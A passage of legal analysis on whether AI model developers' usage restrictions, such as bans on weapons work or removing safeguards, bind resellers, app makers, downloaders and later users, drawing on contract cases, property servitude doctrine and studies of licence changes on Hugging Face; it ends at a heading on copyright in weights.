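Developers revise their policies often, and for a hosted model continued use can count as agreement to the new version. In October 2023 Tile, which makes small tracking devices, emailed its account holders to say that using its app from 26 November would mean accepting new terms. One woman later found the email in her spam folder. Another never knew about it, and opened the app to search for a tracker that she believed a stalker had used against her. The Ninth Circuit held in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) that both had agreed, because they had given Tile their email addresses, the message was clear, and they then used the app. Tile's earlier terms had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users "expressly agree", but the court found that using the app after such an explicit notice was express agreement.

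The judges said that Tile should have done more, such as showing a pop-up the next time someone opened the app, and that a mass email will not always be enough. Five months later the same court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that Thermo Fisher, a laboratory supplier, had emailed to an employee. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit "send"*, unopened emails and an expired opt-out deadline did not amount to agreement. Developers can avoid this argument by requiring existing users to click to accept new terms. Proskauer reports that in a 2026 case against the finance app Cleo AI, updated terms bound users who had accepted them on a clickwrap-style screen, even for past dealings.

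Anthropic's customers can therefore become bound by its November 2026 policy by continuing to use Claude, if they had adequate notice. Terms like these might not cover what a customer does after leaving. When Bright Data closed its Meta accounts, Meta argued that its ban on scraping still applied indefinitely, under a clause that kept parts of the terms in force. The Northern District of California disagreed, because courts are reluctant to read unclear wording as a lifelong promise. It read the clause as preserving claims over what a user did before leaving, and over later sales of data wrongly collected in that period, but not as governing entirely new conduct.

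A developer that releases open weights usually provides no ongoing service that it could withhold from people who reject new terms. A new licence on the download page covers people who download the weights after it is posted. People who already have the weights keep the terms they accepted, unless those terms allowed the developer to change them or the users accept the new terms, perhaps to get an updated model.

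### The parties in the two chains

In the hosted chain, the reseller is a party to the developer's contract. The app maker is also a party if it had to accept the developer's own terms, and as a business it will find it harder than a consumer to argue that it didn't notice them. If the app maker dealt only with the reseller, its contract is with the reseller. The end user is normally not a party to the developer's contract, though the app maker may have included the same restrictions in its own terms.

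In the open-weight chain, the downloader is a party if the developer's page required a click to accept the licence. If the page only displayed a link, it is doubtful under *Specht* and *Nguyen* that the downloader is a party, at least if they are an individual who did not know the terms. The developer also has to prove that the downloader agreed, which may be difficult if it kept no record of who clicked. The later user is a party only if they had notice of the licence and did something that shows agreement to it.

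The clearest non-party is someone who only receives a model's output. Christopher Specht, a plaintiff in Specht v. Netscape, never used SmartDownload. He ran a website, and Netscape argued that its licence bound him because the program helped visitors download his files, which might earn him a commission. The Second Circuit called that benefit "too tenuous and speculative". Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a stranger's website has at least benefited from the model, but has made no agreement with its developer.

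## Passing the terms down a chain of contracts

A developer that has no contract with an app's users can still require the app maker to have one with them. A flow-down clause obliges a party to impose the same restrictions on those it supplies. Dunlop used one to make Dew get written undertakings from other traders before giving them a discount. If every supplier in a chain imposes the restrictions, everyone below the developer has promised their own supplier not to design weapons with the model or remove its safeguards, but most of them have promised the developer nothing.

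### What each link promises

In the hosted chain, the developer's contract requires the reseller to follow the two safety conditions and to include both conditions, and the flow-down clause itself, in its contracts with app makers. The app maker makes the same promises to the reseller and writes the conditions into its own terms. An end user who accepts those terms promises the app maker to follow the conditions.

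Suppose the end user then asks the app how to make an explosive. The app maker can sue or, more realistically, close the account. The developer ordinarily cannot sue the end user for breach of contract, because the two have no contract with each other (the rule of privity). It can sue the reseller if the reseller promised that everyone below it would comply, even if the reseller did nothing wrong itself, but not if the reseller promised only to include the conditions in its contracts and did so. A reseller with thousands of customers has good reason not to guarantee how they will all behave.

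If the app maker leaves the weapons condition out of its terms, the end user has made no promise about weapons, and nobody can sue them for breaking one. The app maker has broken its contract with the reseller, but it has no contract with the developer. The reseller could sue the app maker, but courts usually compensate a claimant only for its own loss, and the reseller may not have lost anything. In practice, the developer would have to press the reseller to cut off the app maker's access.

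Developers of open-weight models can draft the clause in two ways. The first lets the downloader license the model to others, as long as the new licence includes the restrictions. The later user then makes a promise to the downloader, who may be an anonymous Hugging Face user.

The other way is to make the downloader pass on the developer's own licence, in which the developer offers permission directly to whoever receives it. For example, under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux and much other free software, each recipient automatically gets a licence from the original licensor. A later user who accepts a direct licence has a contract with the developer, so the developer doesn't need to rely on the downloader's contract.

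Both methods fail if the downloader uploads the fine-tuned weights without a licence, because later users will not have agreed to any terms. The developer can sue the downloader, if it can identify them, but this will not recover the copies already distributed.

### Clauses in use

Under Anthropic's terms, US government bodies that order Claude through a reseller also contract with Anthropic itself. This avoids part of the problem, because Anthropic does not depend on the reseller to pass on its usage policy.

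Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, to supply a copy of the licence. Under its terms, anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the licence and must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans military uses and the removal of safety measures. But the licence does not require distributors to get a promise from anyone. If a later user never sees the copy, Meta has the same problem Netscape had with the people who downloaded SmartDownload.

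Meta also requires anyone who releases a model built on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This is mostly about giving Meta credit, but it can also help a later user realise that Meta's terms might apply, even if the licence file is missing.

The OpenRAIL-M licence that the BigScience research project wrote for its language model BLOOM requires distributors to include the usage restrictions as an enforceable term in any agreement that governs the model's use or distribution. They must also give recipients a copy of the licence. These duties extend to people who host the model for others, so a company that builds an app on BLOOM has to bind the app's users too. The licence also treats a model distilled from BLOOM's outputs as a derivative to which the restrictions apply. That clause can bind someone who accepted the licence and then distilled the model, but by itself it doesn't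 bind a stranger who found the outputs online.

A downloader may also be unable to comply with every licence at once. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which argues for licences of this type, Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that version 3 of the GPL requires people who pass software on to pass on the freedoms they received. A programmer who merges GPL code with material under a usage restriction might have to break one licence to comply with the other.

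### Suing on somebody else's contract

A developer can sometimes sue an end user on the app maker's contract without being a party to it. English law once ruled this out, as in *Tweddle*. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. The outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to have that right. Either way, the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description.

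Dunlop would have a much better argument today, because Selfridge's undertaking to Dew promised payments to Dunlop by name. This leaves aside the competition rules that now generally forbid suppliers to fix minimum resale prices. An AI developer may have a weaker argument. If a travel company's terms say only that customers must not use the booking assistant to design weapons, they do not identify Anthropic, and the ban mainly protects the public. The travel company would need to add that Anthropic may enforce the ban. Many English commercial contracts also include a standard clause that excludes the Act, so a company that copies its terms from a template could remove the developer's right by accident.

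American courts ask whether the outsider is an intended beneficiary of the contract or an incidental one, who just happens to gain from it. The leading California case is *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), in which an employee sued her employer's payroll company. The California Supreme Court asked whether a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit her, and whether letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. She lost because her employer had hired the payroll company for its own convenience.

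A travel company likewise writes its terms mainly to protect itself. An AI developer has a better chance of enforcing those terms against users if they explicitly give it that right. Apple, for example, requires app makers that write their own licence terms to name Apple as a third-party beneficiary with a right to enforce the terms against the user. AI developers could demand the same from companies that build on their models.

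These rules can let someone outside a contract enforce a promise made in it, but they can't impose that promise on someone who didn't make it. The developer can sue the end user only because the end user promised something to the app maker. If the app maker hid its terms behind a footer link and so never formed a contract with the end user, the developer has nothing to enforce. The output recipient has made no promise to anyone in the chain, so the developer, the reseller and the app maker can't bind the recipient through the contracts they write with each other.

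### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

A long-running Californian lawsuit tests how far a court will let an outsider enforce a software licence. Vizio's smart TVs run on Linux and other programs licensed under the GPL. The GPL requires companies that distribute such programs to supply the source code, the version that people can read and edit. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* recounts that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio TV in 2018 and asked for the code. The Conservancy considered Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in 2021.

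The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy is suing Vizio as a customer, not as the author of the software. It argues that Vizio accepted a contract when it chose to use Linux, and that people who buy Vizio's TVs are third-party beneficiaries of that contract. It also makes a simpler argument that Vizio made a contract with the nonprofit directly. A menu on the TV offered the source code on request, and the nonprofit says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support.

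In December 2023 the court denied Vizio's motion for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the court also held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract claim. The trial was due to start in January 2026 but was delayed because an older case needed the court's time (Kühn, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, 2026). In February the judge found the third-party question unsettled, partly because the two sides disputed the evidence about what the licence was meant to do. Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* reported a new trial date in August.

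These rulings establish only that the claim is arguable, and a trial court's judgment would not bind other courts. An AI developer would also lack an advantage the nonprofit has, because source code plainly benefits the customer who receives it, while a ban on designing weapons benefits the public more than the developer.

In December 2025 the judge in the case also decided that version 2 of the GPL does not require a company to let customers reinstall modified software and keep the device working. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed otherwise. An outsider who wins the right to enforce a contract still gets only what the contract promises. Similarly, a developer suing on a travel company's terms could enforce the weapons ban only as the travel company wrote it.

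### How widely the terms have spread

The idea of Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) dates from 2018, and the licences spread quickly from late 2022. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 209 repositories (project folders) under RAIL licences on Hugging Face in September 2022. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24 percent of the model repositories that had any licence. RAIL licences were less prominent among the most-used models, ranking fourth by number of downloads.

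The share of RAIL licences has since fallen. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) looked at about 1.7 million models. Of the almost 650,000 that had licences, 12.1 percent used RAIL licences and 61.5 percent used ordinary open-source licences. That is about 78,000 models with RAIL licences, so the number had nearly doubled while the share had halved, though the two studies may not have grouped licences in the same way.

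Many of these licences may not contain the weapons condition. McDuff's team ran an online tool that let people build a RAIL licence from ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones, and users created just over 300 licences. They often chose clauses about disinformation, but clauses about warfare, injury and death were among the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing that sort of harm.

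### Whether the terms survive

Two studies from 2025 followed licences down the open-weight chain. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens to a model's licence when programmers build the model into an application. They took 9,112 popular Hugging Face models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that ran them, excluding programs that only mentioned a model in a comment. They then compared the licences of the remaining 136,375 repositories with those of the models.

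By the study's rules, the model's licence conflicted with the licence of the repository it was in in 35.5 percent of 362,424 pairings. In most of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, usually with usage restrictions, and the repository had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache, which lets people do almost anything. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the repository had one too in only 0.4 percent of cases.

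This doesn't prove that a third of programmers broke the law. A program on GitHub often contains only the model's name and fetches the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The permissive licence then covers the programmer's code and not the model. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, as long as the original terms come with it. The result also depends heavily on the rules for spotting a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules, the rate was 3.2 percent. The method also relies on people having labelled their models correctly.

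The study is better evidence about notice. Someone who checks only the licence on a GitHub program will rarely learn that the model inside it has restrictions. Hosted models raise the same problem, since 81.5 percent of repositories that used proprietary AI services also had permissive licences. The problem matters less there, because anyone who runs such a program will usually need their own account with the AI company and will have to deal with its terms when they open one.

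*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the step from a model to its fine-tuned versions, which connects the downloader to the later user. Among 1.86 million Hugging Face models, it found 320,065 links between a parent model and a derived model where the two licences could be compared. The licence label changed in 14.98 percent of these links, or about 48,000.

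Most licence changes were from restrictive licences to more open ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models required distributors to give "all third party recipients" a copy of the agreement and banned various uses. Models derived from Gemma that changed licence most often switched to Apache or MIT, which contain neither term. The average derived model also had a description about half as long as its parent's.

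About 85 percent of the links kept the same licence label. Many of the parent models had permissive licences, so there was no restriction to lose, and the figure is less of an improvement on the GitHub result than it seems. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That is plausible, though some people who changed a label may not have read the original licence.

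A downloader who puts an Apache label on a restricted model has probably broken a promise to the developer. A later user who trusts the label has broken no promise, so the developer would need a right in the weights to object to that person's use. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders to use contracts or gated access as well as labels. A gated page requires people to request access or accept terms before downloading. This helps bind the downloader but doesn't control what happens to the file afterwards.

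### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for answering questions about military matters. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They described ChatBIT as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

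A better flow-down clause would probably not have helped. If the researchers downloaded the model from Meta and accepted its licence, they were already parties to the contract and broke it. If they got a copy from someone else, they may not have promised Meta anything. In either case, Meta would have needed a court with practical power over a Chinese military institute, and it could not take the weights back.

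Meta knew about ChatBIT only because the researchers published a paper. Violations are usually harder to detect. McDuff and colleagues point out that scanning a program's code can show whether it uses a restricted model, but is much less likely to show what the program is for. They call for better tools, such as hidden marks in a model's outputs that would help people trace the outputs to their source.

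A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to its ban. A developer can waive a contractual restriction for anyone it likes, which is one way a safety condition in a licence differs from a law.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users found references to Kimi and asked about them. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin and said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

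Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor reportedly earned about $167 million a month. Moonshot employees at first accused Cursor of violating the licence but later deleted their posts.

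Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot did not mention the display rule or say who had promised what to whom. It may have waived the rule in its contract with Fireworks, or it may have decided not to pursue a good customer. Someone who had read only the public licence could not tell whether Cursor had broken it.

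The disputed term was about credit, which is an easy case for enforcement because anyone could open Cursor and look for the word "Kimi". People outside the company could not have checked its compliance with a ban on weapons work in the same way.

### Open-weight licences in 2026

Kimi K2.5's licence has an attribution rule but no list of forbidden uses, like the licences of several other leading open-weight models. On McDuff and colleagues' list, the developers whose licences still restricted use in May 2025 included Meta, Google and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Tencent. Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi had no such restrictions. DeepSeek had restricted the use of its earlier models but chose the plain MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and NVIDIA left its earlier guardrail clause out of the licence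 it published in April 2026.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a developer cannot restrict downstream use by publishing a separate usage policy alongside the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require recipients to accept it, and lists everything a person must do to redistribute the material. On that reading, anyone who redistributes the model has no duty to pass on the usage policy, and a later user who ignores the policy is still acting within the licence.

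## Restrictions attached to land, goods and copies

A chain of contracts fails as soon as one person in it makes no promise. A servitude would avoid this problem because it is a restriction attached to a thing and binds whoever later acquires it. If the law allowed servitudes on copies of a model, a later user could owe the developer a duty to leave the safeguards in place without having agreed to it. That user could not escape the duty by relying on the rule that a contract burdens only its parties.

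### Land

In 1808 Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square, London, and kept several of the houses around it. The buyer promised, for himself and later owners, to keep the garden free of buildings. It changed hands several times before Moxhay bought it. He knew about the promise but had not made one himself, and he wanted to build. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld an injunction that stopped him from building. A restriction lowers the price of land, and Cottenham thought it unfair that the first buyer could pay the lower price and then resell at the full price to somebody free to build.

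D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, explains that this decision let claimants bypass strict older rules and greatly widened the range of promises that could bind later owners. Its limits were also unclear, since a buyer may know about many kinds of promises. English judges narrowed the rule over the following decades. The buyer still needs notice, which for most modern restrictions comes from a public register. The restriction must be negative, so it can forbid building but cannot require an owner to repair a wall. The claimant must also own nearby land that the restriction benefits, as Tulk did.

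In *London County Council v Allen* (1914), a builder had promised the council not to build on a plot in the path of a possible road. He later transferred the plot to his wife, who built houses on it. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not enforce the promise against her because it owned no land that the promise benefited. One judge regretted that a restriction made for the public's benefit should fail for this reason.

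American law is more permissive. D'Onfro notes that the United States is one of the few countries that allow wide-ranging servitudes requiring an owner to do something. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, attributes much of this permissiveness to public land records, which let a buyer find out about a restriction before paying.

### Ships, tobacco and heel pads

English courts at first seemed ready to treat goods like land. In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), De Mattos had chartered a ship, and its owner then mortgaged it to Gibson, who knew about the charter. Lord Justice Knight Bruce said that, as a general rule, people who acquire land or movable property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should not use it in a way that breaks that contract. De Mattos got a temporary injunction but lost on the facts at the full hearing.

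The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Britain's overseas territories, revived the idea in *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co v Dominion Coal Co* (1926). Dominion Coal had a long charter of a steamship for the summer seasons. A later buyer knew about the charter but refused to honour it, and the Privy Council upheld an injunction. It added that the claimant must have a continuing interest in the thing itself, and it thought Dominion Coal had one in the ship.

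In *Port Line v Ben Line* (1958), Mr Justice Diplock refused to follow the Privy Council's decision in *Strathcona*, which he thought was wrong. Port Line had chartered a ship from a company that then sold it to Ben Line. The government requisitioned the ship and paid Ben Line compensation, which Port Line claimed. Even if *Strathcona* was right, Diplock said, Ben Line would be bound only if it had actually known of Port Line's rights. English courts need not follow the Privy Council, and a High Court ruling like Diplock's does not bind higher courts, so the conflict remains. In *Swiss Bank v Lloyds Bank* (1979), another High Court judge explained *De Mattos* as equity's version of the rule against knowingly interfering with a contract. On that view, the buyer does wrong by helping to break a promise, and no restriction attaches to the ship.

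Manufacturers who tried to attach restrictions to mass-produced goods did worse. The tobacco company Taddy put notices on its boxes and invoices that set a minimum retail price and stated that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to it. The retailer Sterious knew about the notices, but bought the tobacco from a wholesaler and sold it for less. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), the court held that such conditions "do not run with goods". The Court of Appeal agreed the same year in *McGruther v Pitcher*, a case about shoe heel pads sold in boxes with a minimum price printed inside the lid. Taddy's notice took the same approach as a modern clause stating that anyone who uses a model accepts the licence.

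American judges ruled similarly. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a federal appeals court let a discount seller ignore a medicine maker's resale terms, though the seller knew about them. The Supreme Court held in *Dr. Miles* (1911) that a manufacturer's control over later sales depends on agreement, not on having made or first owned the goods. In 2007 the Court overruled a different part of *Dr. Miles*, which had made agreements on minimum prices automatically illegal, but Van Houweling points out that it did not comment on the holding that control depends on agreement.

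Most of these restrictions fixed prices, so the judges may have been worried mainly about competition. Van Houweling thinks this is only part of the explanation, because the judges often objected in general terms to attaching conditions to goods. A developer could still argue that no court in these cases had to consider a restriction meant to prevent harm.

### Records marked "not licensed for radio broadcast"

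Two American cases about phonograph records are a closer analogy to model weights. In 1932 Fred Waring's orchestra recorded two songs for the Victor Talking Machine Company, for $250 each. Waring expected radio stations to play the records, so he had "Not licensed for radio broadcast" printed on the labels. The records sold for 75 cents each. The radio station WDAS bought one and broadcast it. At the time, the Ford Motor Company was paying the orchestra $13,500 for each live radio performance.

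In *Waring v. WDAS Broad. Station, Inc* (1937), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld an injunction against the station. Justice Stern, who wrote the main opinion, held that the orchestra had a property right in its performance, and saw no reason to rule out all restrictions attached to goods when they are sold. He accepted that courts might refuse to enforce a restriction that was capricious or whose breach would be almost impossible to detect. But Waring's restriction had a legitimate purpose, did not affect home listeners and was easy to police, because a broadcast is public. Stern added that Waring had never owned the records, but had given Victor limited permission to reproduce a performance on them. Stern also found unfair competition, the only ground one of his colleagues accepted.

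Three years later the Second Circuit disagreed on similar facts. W.B.O. Broadcasting bought records by Paul Whiteman's orchestra from a distributor and played them on the air. The distributor had promised the manufacturer, RCA, that it would resell some of them only for home use. In *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940), Judge Learned Hand assumed that the broadcaster knew about both the labels on the records and the promise, and held that it could ignore them.

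Hand reasoned that any right in the performance was only a right to stop people copying it. The broadcaster had copied nothing, and Hand thought the right ended anyway when the records went on sale. After that, anyone who heard a record could copy the performance, so he considered it absurd to stop the record's owner from playing it. He also objected that enforcing the label would let performers keep partial control forever, a monopoly Congress had never granted. Restrictions on goods after an outright sale, he wrote, needed "some exceptional reason".

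He accepted that the broadcasts were unlawful in Pennsylvania but refused an injunction because it would also have stopped them in places where they were lawful. A developer that relied on *Waring* to remove a model from the internet might face the same objection.

In *Capitol Records v. Mercury Records* (1955), the Second Circuit rejected part of Hand's reasoning, holding over his dissent that under New York law the sale of records does not end the right to stop others copying them. The decision concerned copying, so it did not revive the idea of a servitude on the record itself, and D'Onfro finds very few cases anywhere that openly enforce one.

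The notice on a record label resembles a licence file shipped with model weights. A record company and a developer both distribute many cheap copies of something that was expensive to make. Each attaches a short notice for everyone who gets a copy, including people who dealt only with a middleman, and each wants to forbid some uses while allowing others. Both want to protect the content of the copy, but it may be uncertain whether they have any right in that content. Stern and Hand reached different results largely because they disagreed about that right.

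Stern's approach would support some safety conditions better than others. Preventing weapons development is at least as legitimate an aim as protecting musicians' fees. But someone who asks a model running on a home computer about explosives leaves no public trace, and Stern treated undetectable breaches as a reason not to enforce a restriction. It is easier to catch someone who publishes a model without its safeguards, since anyone can download and test it.

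### Why the law limits new kinds of property

Courts that refuse servitudes on goods are applying a wider rule, that people cannot invent new kinds of property right. Lawyers call it the *numerus clausus*, or closed list. A homeowner can sell, lease or mortgage the house, but cannot create some other kind of right in it and require strangers to respect it. Civil law countries such as Germany treat the rule as a formal principle, while common law judges have mostly followed it without naming it.

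In 2000, Henry Smith and another American property scholar, Thomas Merrill, explained the rule as a way to limit the work of finding out what binds you. If the owner of a watch could sell somebody the right to use it on Mondays, and this right bound later buyers, everyone buying a watch would have to check for Monday rights, even though most watches had none. The people who made the deal would have little reason to avoid causing this work, because they would not have to do it themselves. An unusual contract causes less trouble because strangers can usually ignore it.

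Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman put more weight on verification. Buyers need a reliable way to check what the seller owns. With most goods, it is easy to treat whoever has the thing as owning all the rights in it. Land has registries, which make it practical to divide the rights between several people. This account leaves more room for new restrictions than Merrill and Smith's does, because a good registry might solve the verification problem, whereas even perfect notice would not save people the time it takes to read and understand restrictions.

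In 1928 the American law professor Zechariah Chafee suggested that modern business might need "a limited departure from the free transfer of chattels" (goods), and Stern quoted him in *Waring*. Chafee knew that people investigate a seller's title to land carefully but buy and sell goods quickly, though he did not treat this as decisive. When he returned to the subject in 1956, he found few new cases. He had become more cautious, and thought that the need for goods to move freely gave courts a stronger reason to hesitate before burdening later owners.

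### Cheap notice and digital goods

A developer can attach pages of text to a digital file at almost no cost. Klerman and Bechtold (2024), in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue that technology can now give notice of restrictions on physical goods too. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they suggest tools such as QR codes, radio tags and searchable registries. Anyone wanting to enforce a restriction would have to register it, keep their contact details up to date and pay renewal fees. Restrictions that nobody valued would then lapse, and an owner wanting to remove one would know whom to ask.

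A registry of restricted models would be easy to start, because Hugging Face already displays licence labels, but harder to keep accurate. Uploaders sometimes change the label, and the registry would have to recognise a model even after someone had renamed and fine-tuned it.

Van Houweling had already questioned how much easily given notice achieves. People rarely read the terms on inexpensive products, and doing so may not be worth their time. She also worried that restrictions outlive their usefulness and can harm outsiders. For example, changing the licence of the operating system Linux would require permission from all of its thousands of contributors. Someone who merges several restricted models could face a smaller version of this problem.

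Van Houweling objected to some digital licences more than others. Microsoft's licence for Windows Vista banned reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works) and limited resale, though copyright law often allows both. She thought this raised nearly all the traditional objections to servitudes. The GPL and the Creative Commons licences troubled her less, because they mostly give conditional permission for things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Anyone who wants to copy someone else's work has to look for permission anyway, so a condition on that permission adds little to the effort of finding out what is allowed.

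On this test, an open-weight licence is like the GPL only if the developer has a right to forbid copying the weights. Without that right, the licence is closer to the Vista terms, because it restricts something people could otherwise do freely. A ban on asking the model about weapons is closer to the Vista terms either way, since copyright mainly covers copying and distribution, not what people use a copy for.

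Mulligan (2014), in *The Cost of Personal Property Servitudes*, argued more broadly that simple, standard rights suit things that are cheap, interchangeable and casually handled. Digital goods fit this description better than land does, so she concluded that the simple rules for goods should govern their use, not the long and flexible terms in licences. Many model files also fit it, since people download them free and try several in an afternoon. A hospital choosing a model for diagnosis is more like a buyer of land, because it has good reason to investigate first.

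Some courts have recently let restrictions follow goods by treating them as contract terms. D'Onfro's main example is Tamko, which makes roofing shingles and prints terms on the packaging that are meant to bind the building's owner and even some later buyers. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit held homeowners to these terms because the roofers who opened the packages had acted as their agents. D'Onfro thinks courts are creating servitudes in such cases without noticing. A company that hires a contractor to download and install a model might become bound in the same way. The travel company's customers differ because they did not hire the travel company to obtain a model for them.

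### The burden on a fine-tuned copy

Servitudes are of little use in the hosted chain because the end user never acquires the model. In the open-weight chain, a developer would have to identify the thing that carries the burden. Moxhay bought the same garden that Tulk had sold, and the buyer in *Strathcona* bought the same ship that Dominion Coal had chartered. With a downloaded model, however, the downloader keeps one copy, Hugging Face stores another, and the later user's computer makes a third, so the later user has not taken over anything that the downloader had.

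A servitude would probably have to burden the pattern of numbers in the weights, since that is the only thing the developer, the downloader and later users all share. A later user's hard drive is a poor candidate because the developer never owned or sold it, and the downloader's file is ruled out because it stays with the downloader. A servitude on the pattern would affect everyone who had a copy, and would work much like an intellectual property right.

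A developer that already owns such a right hardly needs a servitude, and for one that doesn't, a servitude would give it control over information that nobody owns, which Hand refused to allow. Henderson and Lemley make a related point about the earliest version of Mickey Mouse, which came from Disney but can now be copied by anyone because the copyright has expired.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to identify what a restriction is attached to. The downloader's new weights differ from the developer's, sometimes only slightly. Someone might then merge them with weights from a second model, or distil them into a student model that contains none of the original weights. When an owner divides a field, a surveyor can still show which parts carry a restriction, but there is no agreed test for how much a model must change before it becomes a different thing.

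### What the restriction would benefit

English land law would also require the developer to own something nearby that the restriction benefits. The obvious candidate is the developer's reputation. In *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959), a California court enforced a promise about damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad. The first buyer had agreed to repackage the salad so that customers would not associate it with Kraft, but then sold it to someone who did not repackage it. D'Onfro reports that the court treated the maker's goodwill as a kind of property and compared it to benefited land.

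Meta could make a similar argument about a model that has "Llama" in its name but no safeguards, because people may blame Meta for what the model does. The argument is weaker if the uploader has removed the name. It also fits the weapons condition poorly, because that condition mainly protects the people a weapon might injure. Like the council in *Allen*, Meta would be trying to protect the public without owning anything that the restriction benefits.

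The wording of the conditions matters too. Bans on weapons development and on removing safeguards are both negative, meaning that they forbid conduct rather than require it. A duty to install a replacement guardrail, or to give the next person a copy of the licence, is positive, and a positive duty would not bind a later owner of land in England. The later user's copy arrived without safeguards, so that user has none to remove, and the developer would need a ban on using the model without them.

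Even under *De Mattos*, a restriction would not bind someone who had no notice of it, so a later user whose copy came without a licence file is not bound unless they learned of the restriction in another way. The case is stronger against someone who deliberately downloads a version of Llama advertised as "uncensored", because the name and the advertisement suggest that somebody may have broken Meta's terms. However, such a suspicion would probably not be enough on Diplock's view.

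D'Onfro would prefer courts to reject servitudes on goods altogether, but she proposes rules in case they do not. A restriction on use could bind a buyer who had notice, unless it was irrational, unconscionable or unreasonably harmful to competition. It could not bind anyone without notice, and buyers from charity shops or scrapyards would usually take goods free of any restriction that was not durably marked on them. A separate licence file is not a very durable mark, since anyone can delete it. Some file formats can store licence details alongside the model weights, but people can edit those details too.

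### Whether a safety purpose changes the answer

Safety conditions avoid some of the usual objections to servitudes because they do not fix prices and can protect outsiders. Van Houweling was worried about terms that harm outsiders, such as bans on publishing reviews of software. A ban on building weapons of mass destruction probably has the "exceptional reason" that Hand required, if any restriction does.

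However, a good purpose does not make the restriction easier to discover or understand. Each developer can write its own restrictions, and courts would have to decide which ones served safety. They could avoid much of this work by recognising only one simple, uniform ban, such as one on weapons of mass destruction. But a rule that applied to everyone, whatever their licence said, would be much like legislation.

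D'Onfro argues that legislatures should create servitudes on goods if there is a real need for them. Parliament has done something similar for land. After *Allen*, it gave local authorities power to enforce certain promises even when they own no land that benefits. Under the Environment Act 2021, approved bodies can hold conservation covenants, which bind later owners of land in England for the public good. Neither power extends to goods or computer files.

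## What a developer owns in model weights and outputs

The argument that usage restrictions bind only the people who agreed to them still depends on the unstated premise that the developer has no exclusive right in whatever the downstream user is using.

Meta once acted as though it owned a copyright in its model weights. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a copyright owner send such notices, and a site that promptly removes the material is usually safe from a claim for damages. Many of the people sharing the leaked weights had probably never dealt with Meta, so it relied on copyright instead of contract.

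Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on its takedown notices as the model spread and people began to contest them. Someone who objects to a notice can usually get the material restored unless the sender sues. To continue, Meta would eventually have had to ask a court to decide whether it owned a copyright in the weights, and it never asked.

### Copyright in weights

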